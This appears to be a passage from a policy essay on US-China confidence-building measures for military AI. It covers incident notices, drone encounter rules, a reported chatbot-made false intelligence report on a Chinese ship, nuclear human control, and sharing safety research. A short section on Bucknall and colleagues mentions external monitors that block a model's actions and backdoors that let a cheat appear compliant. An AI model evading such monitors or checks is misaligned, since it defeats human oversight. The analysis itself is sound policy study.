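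A notice cannot show whether the act was deliberate. A government that wanted to test its ability to shut down Chinese hospitals could send the same notice, blaming a faulty agent. A false launch notice is easier to expose because it is sent before the launch and the missile's path contradicts it, whereas an incident notice describes something that has already happened.

The value of the notice therefore depends on how often an attacker would send one too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate. They believe the United States would promptly report 60% of real accidents, and would send a false notice as cover in 20% of deliberate attacks. When a notice arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack drops to

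(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 8%

If officials initially see a 20% chance that an incident was an attack, and think an attacker would send a notice as often as an innocent government, receiving a notice leaves the chance at 20%. If they think an attacker would be less likely to send one, silence could raise the chance to about 33%. If the channel has worked so well that they expect a report of 95% of accidents, silence could raise it to 80%. But silence might only mean that the company's lawyers hadn't yet agreed on whom to call, so a reliable channel would make a company's delay more dangerous for both countries.

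The company could offer its records of the agent's instructions, which might show that nobody told it to attack a hospital. But the records would come from the suspect, and there is no outside inspector that both governments trust. They would also show how the agent got in, and other hospitals, including American ones, might have the same weakness. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma applies here too, because the United States would be most reluctant to hand over the evidence that would most reassure China.

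Karson and Koh's rule that the channel should not handle clearly adversarial acts by a state doesn't help yet, because nobody in Beijing knows whether the incident is such an act. The company might also discover that a customer had given the agent the order. The notice would then be about misuse, and Beijing would want to know whether the customer was a criminal or a front for an intelligence agency.

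The roles could be reversed, with a Chinese model and an American hospital. If the developer had published the model's weights, anyone in the world could be running it. Beijing might honestly reply that it did not know who was responsible, and American officials would have little reason to be satisfied with that answer.

Godek and Elmgren's review after each incident would help more than the notice in judging intent. Months later, specialists could compare the first notice with the hospital's computer records, much as American and Soviet officers went over photographs of a disputed pass. Each notice that proved accurate would make the next one easier to believe, though a government planning a single attack could send honest notices until then.

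## Rules for AI in military encounters

A channel for AI incidents carries a warning after something has gone wrong, but rules of conduct have to work earlier, while two forces are close to each other. Most existing rules assume that both sides have crews. On March 14, 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that these actions would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew.

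INCSEA does not clearly cover uncrewed craft because its definitions refer to "manned" military aircraft and to warships with a commissioned commander and a crew under naval discipline. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, finds similar gaps in the rules that the United States and China adopted later. The definitions in their 2014 memorandum and in the regional Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The 2015 annex on air encounters is ambiguous about how to avoid colliding with a drone and offers little guidance for encounters between two drones.

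Even if the definitions changed, some rules would not protect the equipment a drone relies on. The 2014 memorandum tells commanders not to shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it doesn't tell them not to blind a drone's camera or jam its control link. It also forbids either side to board or salvage the other's military craft without consent, but that rule may not protect craft outside the definitions. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days. Beijing said its sailors had removed an unidentified object that might have endangered shipping.

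### What changes when nobody is aboard

Under INCSEA, crews exchange signals, an officer decides whether to turn away, and an admiral can reprimand him if he doesn't. An uncrewed boat may have no radio that works on the usual frequencies. Its operator may be a thousand miles away or watching twenty other boats.

Uncrewed boats make intent harder to read. If one cuts across a destroyer's bow, the destroyer's captain can't tell whether someone steered it there, its software misjudged the distance, or a third party jammed its link. It might also be carrying explosives. Ukraine has used explosive uncrewed boats against Russia's Black Sea Fleet, so captains now have a reason to fire on an approaching uncrewed boat sooner than they would on a trawler. The boat's owner has no crew to defend, so it can program the boat never to shoot first. That would close off one route to inadvertent escalation,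 but the destroyer's captain can't tell that the boat has been programmed this way.

Using drones also changes how a navy enforces discipline, partly for the better. It can instruct all its drones to keep their distance with one overnight update, rather than having to persuade each pilot. But it can reverse the update just as quickly, and a software error that endangers one encounter will recur in every drone that has it.

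Speed matters most when both sides fear being hit first. Shugart argues that in missile warfare at sea, the side that first attacks effectively tends to win, and that Chinese doctrine stresses sudden strikes to seize control of the air and of information. AI systems that decide faster, or help officers do so, would leave less time to find out that a collision was an accident.

Uncrewed craft are also easier to attack, because ramming one kills nobody. Shugart describes a possible stability-instability paradox, in which states harass each other's drones more often but each clash is less likely to lead to war. The best evidence that these clashes are less likely to escalate comes from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it would have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned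 aircraft.

Whether drones make the relationship safer overall depends partly on how often the rival destroys them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crewed aircraft collide once in 25 years and each collision has a 1 in 4 chance of starting a fight, so the yearly risk is about 1%. If drones replace the crewed aircraft and the rival destroys two a year, each with a 1 in 400 chance of starting a fight, the risk halves to about 0.5%. If drones are so cheap that the rival destroys twenty a year, the risk rises to about 5%. So a rule against ramming drones could be worth having even though each ramming is less likely to start a fight than a collision between crewed aircraft.

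### Proposals for uncrewed forces

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, was an early proposal for such rules. It called for an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modeled on INCSEA, to reduce accidents and make it clearer how far humans intended a machine's actions. It also suggested marking autonomous craft so that others could recognize them, keeping them out of some areas, and keeping humans in strict control of nuclear launches.

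Shugart's proposals for the United States and China are more specific, and he gives Washington three ways to pursue them. It could declare, alone or with like-minded countries, that it will apply the 2014 and 2015 rules and the regional code to uncrewed craft. It could negotiate small revisions with China that extend those texts to such craft. Or it could seek new agreements, which might include the more ambitious measures in the table. The table's second and third columns are a judgment about how each would fare.

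| Proposal | Could the other side see a breach? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the existing rules to uncrewed craft | Usually, because it is present | China objects to many of the flights that the rules would protect |
| Standard signals and markings | Yes | A marking shows which craft a rival can ram without killing anyone |
| Areas where uncrewed craft carry no weapons | Only if the weapons are visible | The two sides would declare the areas in a crisis, when they trust each other least |
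| Notice that a craft is out of control | Not reliably | A government can blame a fault for a deliberate intrusion |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Not without inspections | It limits what each side may build |

Extending the existing rules is probably the easiest step for encounters on the open ocean. Off the Chinese coast, it would run into the old dispute over whether American forces should be there at all. Drones may make that dispute worse. They are part of the reason American reconnaissance flights have increased, and a Chinese pilot who interferes with a drone doesn't risk killing an American crew. By agreeing to the rules, Beijing would give up a form of pressure that has just become less risky. A unilateral American declaration would not need Beijing's consent, but Shugart concedes that it could make China more suspicious.

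Predictable behavior can also be exploited. If a rival knows that a drone boat always turns away to avoid a collision, it can herd the boat by steering toward it. Soviet captains tried this against crewed ships in the 1960s, but they could never be sure that the other captain would turn. A navy may therefore prefer to publish how its drones will signal but leave some doubt about when they will give way.

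Like a launch notice, a notice that a craft has "gone rogue," in Shugart's phrase, protects the sender from a misreading. But losing control of a craft is embarrassing, unlike testing a missile, and the notice gives the other side an opportunity to capture the craft and examine it.

The ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft is a capability limit, even if its purpose is safety. It would need to define "uncrewed craft" carefully, since a ballistic missile is an uncrewed craft that can carry a nuclear weapon. The practical aim would be to rule out drones that patrol with a nuclear warhead, because a fault or capture could put the weapon in the wrong hands.

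Shugart thinks limits on uncrewed weapons themselves are unlikely to succeed because such weapons have been so useful in Ukraine. He recommends focusing on conduct that each side can verify. Based on scenario exercises, however, he thinks such measures may do little in a full-blown crisis. Several agreements to reduce tension along the border between India and China did not stop their soldiers from killing each other there in 2020, although the agreements may have kept the death toll down.

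A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The same year, the United States sponsored a political declaration on military AI, which calls for states to keep the ability to switch off systems that misbehave. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Both texts cover how a military manages its own systems, but not what two rival drones should do when they meet. The United States and China don't appear to have announced an amendment extending their encounter rules to uncrewed craft.

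### The Chinese cargo ship

AI can also cause a dangerous encounter without steering anything, by persuading people to start one. A chatbot nearly did this with the Chinese cargo ship during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts came from an analyst at a special operations command, who had asked a chatbot about the ship using intelligence related to its manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot reportedly combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. This second step may have done as much harm as the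 first, because readers who might have doubted a chatbot's answer saw a document that looked like the reports they usually trusted.

Some parts of the story have more sources than others. Four anonymous people familiar with the episode told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air. The best-known lines, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war," come from a single source.

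No American official appears to have confirmed or denied the account on the record. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

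Retelling has changed the story a little. The Huxiu column says the chatbot reported that the parts were on their way to Iran, and it credits a senior analyst with stopping the operation. But The Straits Times notes that CNN did not say where the ship was bound, and the CNN extract credits unnamed "officials." The evidence also doesn't show that a war was close. The crew might have let the Americans carry out a humiliating search and left Beijing to protest. Still, an armed boarding of a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been a serious crisis, and four sources are enough to take the episode seriously.

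Requiring a human to take part in military decisions would not have prevented the near miss. A human analyst asked the question and circulated the report, human officials ordered the planes into the air, and a human would have given the order to board. People caught the mistake by going back to the underlying intelligence, which a rule about human involvement doesn't require. CNN found no single standard across the American military for verifying what AI produces, although under Pentagon principles its AI systems should be traceable and reliable.

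Research on how people use chatbots strengthens this worry. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton business school study that found users spend less and less time checking a model's answers, and rely on its judgment even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender." An officer with thirty seconds to approve a target might do little more than accept the model's recommendation, though office users are an imperfect guide to trained officers.

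Much depends on how the military uses the time AI saves. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official told reporters the aim was to help troops find and strike targets more quickly, while special operations officials described AI as a way to give troops more time. Shen Yi, a specialist on cyberspace governance at Fudan University, told Feng that faster analysis becomes dangerous when speed takes precedence over verification.

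Distrust of digital information can also do harm. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that adversaries' use of simple AI tools was eroding leaders' confidence in such information. Commanders who doubt what they see on a screen may also doubt a rival's honest notice that its drone has lost contact.

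### Human control of nuclear weapons

The firmest commitment between the United States and China on military AI concerns the use of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently, but the nuclear commitment is firmer because it requires humans to control a specific decision. However, it comes from official accounts of the meeting, not a signed agreement, and Biden left office two months later.

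The commitment is close to the line between an operational safety measure and a capability limit. It leaves both countries free to build as many warheads and missiles as they like, but it rules out a machine that could launch them by itself. For most governments that is no loss, because leaders who have long made sure that no general can fire without permission have little wish to give a computer that power. The same motive made early Soviet warhead locks plausible without inspection.

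A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in a first strike might be less willing to promise human control over nuclear launches, since an automatic system could still retaliate after they were dead. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, though by most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision. For a state in that position, the promise takes away more than the freedom to be reckless, and a state with a more vulnerable command gives up more. The promise is therefore mainly a safety measure for the United States and slightly more of a limit for China.

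Neither side could check the other's compliance, because that would mean examining how orders travel from the leader to the missile crews. An enemy planning to cut those links would want to know exactly that. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma is about as severe here as it could be. The promise can still hold if each government wants control for its own reasons, but it offers little reassurance to a government that has come to doubt the other side does.

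The cargo ship example also shows a gap in the Lima wording, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president who decides alone, relying on a confident but false AI-written warning of an attack, has still kept human control over the decision. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. A similar promise with China would be more useful than the Lima wording, but even harder to verify.

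Some uses of AI around nuclear weapons do not weaken human control. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American agencies have used AI to test whether hostile AI systems could crack nuclear codes.

### What officials said after Shenzhen

By the American account, Trump and Xi extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons when they met in November 2026. According to Reuters, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

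Taken literally, the first of these rules would forbid the automatic guns that warships already use against incoming missiles, because no sailor can approve each shot in time. The others would allow those guns, along with any drone action that falls short of "major," which covers most of the encounters that worry Shugart. Bessent presumably meant the narrower version, since the United States is spending heavily on weapons that could work with less human control.

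The Chinese account is more general. Catherine Thorbecke reports that it called for keeping AI "always under human control," which might mean that a person must approve each shot or only that a commander can switch the weapon off. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. This is believable for the narrow version, because a ban on machines starting major operations by themselves would remove almost no capability from either military. Requiring human approval for individual weapons, however, would limit capability. A drone that needs permission to fire can't do so once an enemy jams its link, so the side with better communications would lose less under the rule.

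Compliance would be hard to check under either version. A navy can photograph a drone that comes too close and record whether it answered a signal, but a drone that fires after its operator approves looks the same from outside as one that fires on its own. Records of the approval exist only on the owner's computers, where the owner can alter them. The two militaries could therefore argue from evidence, as the American and Soviet navies did, about whether a rule on distance, signals or jamming had been broken, but they would have to trust each other's accounts of who made the decision to fire.

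## Sharing AI safety knowledge with a rival

Two navies can agree on how their drones should signal without teaching each other anything about drones. Helping a rival make its AI systems safer is harder to limit, because it gives the rival new knowledge. Americans who favor such help often cite the permissive action link. Jason Matheny, who served on the US National Security Commission on AI and later became president of RAND, has called for a "permissive action link for AI."

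In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its 2021 final report, the commission urged the government to fund research on features that would keep unauthorized people from using an AI weapon or changing its settings. The United States could then share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate." But the commission added in a note that it wasn't clear whether AI had an equivalent of a PAL. An equivalent would have to make unauthorized or accidental escalation by an AI system less likely without greatly improving its military performance.

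Both the commission and RAND write that the United States shared the lock technology with the Soviet Union. According to Ding, the United States shared only the idea, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest.

### A lock that won't come apart from the weapon

The commission described two dangers. A coded lock could probably keep a thief from using an armed drone, which is close to the original purpose of the warhead locks. Keeping the drone's software from attacking something nobody told it to attack is a new problem, because a warhead doesn't act on its own.

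Locks work well on warheads because even a modern lock, which engineers build into the weapon, leaves the bomb as destructive as before. An AI model's behavior, by contrast, comes from its weights, and developers who want to improve that behavior usually have to adjust the same weights that make the model useful.

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the models much more helpful. They ask people to compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model until it gives answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. A state that taught a rival to do RLHF well would be helping it build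 models that are more useful as well as safer. RAND adds that a developer can use the method to instill Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom.

RAND also describes less direct routes from safety to capability. A developer can train a model on a test of how well it carries out cyberattacks. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Those designs were no safer, but they help developers short of computing power, such as Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips.

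Protecting a model's weights from theft is closer to a lock, because it doesn't make the model more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest common standards for this, with each country building its own version, as countries already do with encryption equipment. No country would have to install a foreign device, which would avoid the Pakistani worry about a hidden switch. But guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers, and it doesn't apply to developers that publish their weights. American spies might also prefer that Chinese weights stay easy to steal.

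A system that monitors a model from outside and can block its actions is also fairly separate from the model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate on testing such monitors at less risk than on testing the models themselves, but they warn that present safeguards offer limited guarantees, particularly for systems that act on their own. An owner who trusts a monitor may also give the model more dangerous work, the same kind of drawback that Americans feared in warhead locks.

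### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers at Western institutions, compared kinds of technical safety work that rivals might do together. They considered four risks:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival's AI more than the state's own.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic matters. Two countries that study how AI might attack their computer networks, for example, may have to describe those networks.
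- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They assessed four areas for these risks. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and definitions, including standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared tools, from testing software to a common computing cluster. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table summarizes their discussion.

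| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Enables harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Little, if it only confirms known facts | Little, for the same reason | Possible, if it needs details of chips or data centers | A backdoor could let a cheat appear to comply |
| Shared protocols | Very little | Very little | Little, if they avoid sensitive topics | Not directly, but states can bend standards to their advantage |
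| Infrastructure | Possible, because tools have many uses | Possible, though shared use makes it easier to notice | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Rivals could misuse computing power or plant backdoors |
| Evaluations | Little directly | Possible, through methods of drawing out a model's full abilities | Yes, for tests of hacking or weapons skills | Possible, if testers get inside access to models |

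Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research and protocols as the easier areas for cooperation. Verification mostly confirms or refutes a claim, so an inspector who checks whether a company trained a model on particular data learns less than one who sets out to discover what the data was. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty. Protocols carry little risk because they mainly record what both sides already know.

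Their rating of verification applies to the research, but not necessarily to its use. American and Chinese scientists could publicly develop a method for checking a data center's computing power and reward anyone who finds a backdoor in the method. Using it might still require admitting inspectors who could see the data center's security systems, which is Coe and Vaynman's dilemma again. Much of this research would also serve agreements that limit AI training, so its main use may be to limit capability.

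Part of it would help with accidents, however. Bucknall and colleagues include methods for confirming that an audit's reported results are accurate. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital network, such a method might give Beijing a reason to believe the AI company's own records. The commission similarly proposed that AI weapons produce records that outsiders could authenticate and spot-check if they suspected a violation. A navy accused of letting a drone fire by itself could then offer those records as evidence. But the techniques are at an early stage, and a government with something to hide could still refuse the check.

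Protocols are open to political abuse because governments and companies often push for international standards that favor them. Bucknall and colleagues cite a world trade rule that calls for countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. China has used this rule to justify making foreign companies follow standards that Chinese organizations had largely written. The researchers consider such abuse the exception, but AI standards would attract more of it as they became more important.

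Bucknall and colleagues assess risks and leave the measurement of benefits to later research. An area can therefore look suitable for cooperation because the two sides would exchange little of value. This is a concern with protocols, since writing down what both sides already know teaches them little. Protocols can still help when people know what to do but don't do it. The space debris guidelines, for example, asked rocket operators to empty their tanks, which was useful advice even though it wasn't new. In AI, people may more often lack the knowledge itself, because even the leading developers don't have reliable ways to make a model safe.

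### Why testing is hard to share

Ding's finding that complicated safety technology passes only between engineers who know and trust each other applies most strongly to evaluations. A written rule can require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but testing well takes skill, since a model may fail a task it could do if prompted differently. Testers learn from experience how to draw out a model's full ability and when to doubt a low score, and much of that knowledge is tacit.

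Knowledge used to test AI models can also improve them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step," which greatly improved performance on many tasks. That made the instruction valuable for testing, but developers also added it to the standing instructions of some of their products. Anyone can pass on such a trick in a sentence. Subtler ones might take months of working side by side to teach, and a rival's visiting engineers could use what they learned to build a stronger model.

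The know-how that makes a test trustworthy is thus hard to share on paper and risky to share in person, but rivals can reduce the difficulty by choosing less sensitive subjects. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content reveals much less than testing whether it can hack a power station, and writing test questions together is safer than giving a rival access to an unreleased model. These subjects could give AI cooperation a starting point, as early work on containers did for American and Russian talks on warhead safety, though they don't address the worst dangers.

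Verification research might also build the relationships needed to share safety knowledge. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a precedent, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment made progress on arms control easier, and some of the scientists who met there later worked together on warhead safety. AI specialists also have precise technical questions to answer, but no treaty depends on the results, as one did in 1988.

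### What contact there is

Researchers in the United States and China write more papers together than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and kept that position. The study's figures stop before 2023, however, and most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Co-authors at universities usually work with published methods, so the number of joint papers is a poor measure of contact between the people who test frontier models.

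Scientists also meet in unofficial dialogues, as physicists did at Pugwash. In one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese researchers met in Venice and recommended work on verification. Other meetings concern what the official talks should cover. In October 2026, experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington discussed practical ways to conduct those talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

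Government institutes have done the most technical work, but mostly among allies. The British and American institutes tested an OpenAI model together before its release in 2024, and a wider network of institutes ran a trial exercise with British and Singaporean software. RAND noted in January 2025 that China had no official national institute like these, although several Chinese organizations did similar work. The next month, a group of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country abroad. The association and CAISI, the American institute's successor, don't appear to have tested a model together. China and the United States both took part in an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in 2024 and drew on experts from 30 countries.

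Some Americans doubt that China wants to join the existing institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, describes as a rival to the British and American institutes. Even if it is a rival, the proposal could be a sincere offer of cooperation, since a country that joins late has reason to prefer an organization it helped design.

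The most important new plan is for the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models, which Bessent expects to happen. The exchange would also cover ways of keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has reported that it has begun. "Best practices" could mean a protocol that requires developers to run certain tests, which Bucknall and colleagues would consider fairly safe. It could also mean showing Chinese engineers how to run the tests, which falls in an area those researchers consider difficult. Officials will probably find a protocol much easier to defend at home.

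Bessent has not always described the talks as an exchange. In May he told CNBC that the United States would settle on its own best practices and values and "then roll those out to the world." He also doubted that there would be talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Describing the talks this way could cause trouble, since a Chinese general once insisted that Washington call the two countries' nuclear cooperation mutually beneficial. China does have experience to share. According to RAND, all three of the AI regulations China had in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still only discussing it. That experience would be useful for an incident channel, and sharing it would reveal little about how to build a model.

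Former American officials favor the talks for a different reason. They argue that safety talks would show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That may persuade skeptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to send diplomats rather than engineers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that some experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. On both subjects, the two sides could begin with procedures before discussing any models.

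### Would sharing give much away?

One argument for sharing is that China already has most of what American safety researchers know. The basic papers on RLHF are public, and so is much of the software for testing models, including the British institute's. Secrecy may not protect the rest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarizes work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got through the security around the first atomic bombs. He concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if developers matched that security.

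RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. This is a reasonable argument for withholding methods that make models more capable, but a weak one for withholding methods of protecting model weights, where a delay only gives thieves more time to steal them. The argument from publication is also limited, because if Chinese developers already have everything useful from published papers, an official exchange would give away little but also achieve little. An exchange is worthwhile only if engineers know things that don't get into papers, and RAND wants to protect some of that knowledge.

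The best-known evidence that contact spreads capability comes from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. Bucknall and colleagues write that American ventures of this kind gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. But the gains went both ways. In 2015 a team at the laboratory under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI research around the world. The laboratory shows what close contact can do, but it was a commercial venture meant to improve technology, so a narrower exchange on safety might not have the same effect.

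Capability can also spread without contact, as American agencies say it has through distillation. In RAND's example, interpretability research led to more efficient designs, which doesn't require engineers to meet either. Both are reasons to be careful about products and publications, but banning meetings would address neither problem.

The last objection is that a safer rival may deploy AI faster, which is risk compensation on a larger scale. RAND compares safety techniques to "seatbelts and brakes" that would let Chinese organizations drive faster. China might become a stronger competitor, or its military might adopt AI that was slightly safer but still unreliable. The effects of an accident could also spread beyond China. RAND's precedent is the American fear that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks. Pakistan never got the locks, so that fear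 was never tested.

RLHF, a technique that developers valued partly for safety, provides more direct evidence. OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which gained a million users within days of its release in late 2022. A chatbot that insulted its users or ignored their questions would have been much harder to sell, so the technique helped put AI into very wide use. This doesn't show that RLHF did more harm than good, since other developers were also working on chatbots and some would have released worse-behaved ones.

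This objection is weaker if, as the commission thought, Russia and China are likely to field AI weapons after less rigorous testing than American ones receive. In that case fear of accidents isn't holding them back, and the model by Stafford and colleagues suggests that such rivals are the safest to help. An American who believes that China is reckless everywhere therefore has little reason to worry that safety help will embolden it.

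The commission's evidence was thin because it relied partly on the absence of published Chinese procedures, and China might have secret ones. China's armed forces could also be careless with reconnaissance drones but very careful with anything near a nuclear weapon, in which case the effect of sharing safety knowledge would depend on how the software was used. Washington would need to know which uses the Chinese military avoids because it considers the software unreliable. Chinese specialists are among the few people who could provide that information, but they would have good reason not to.
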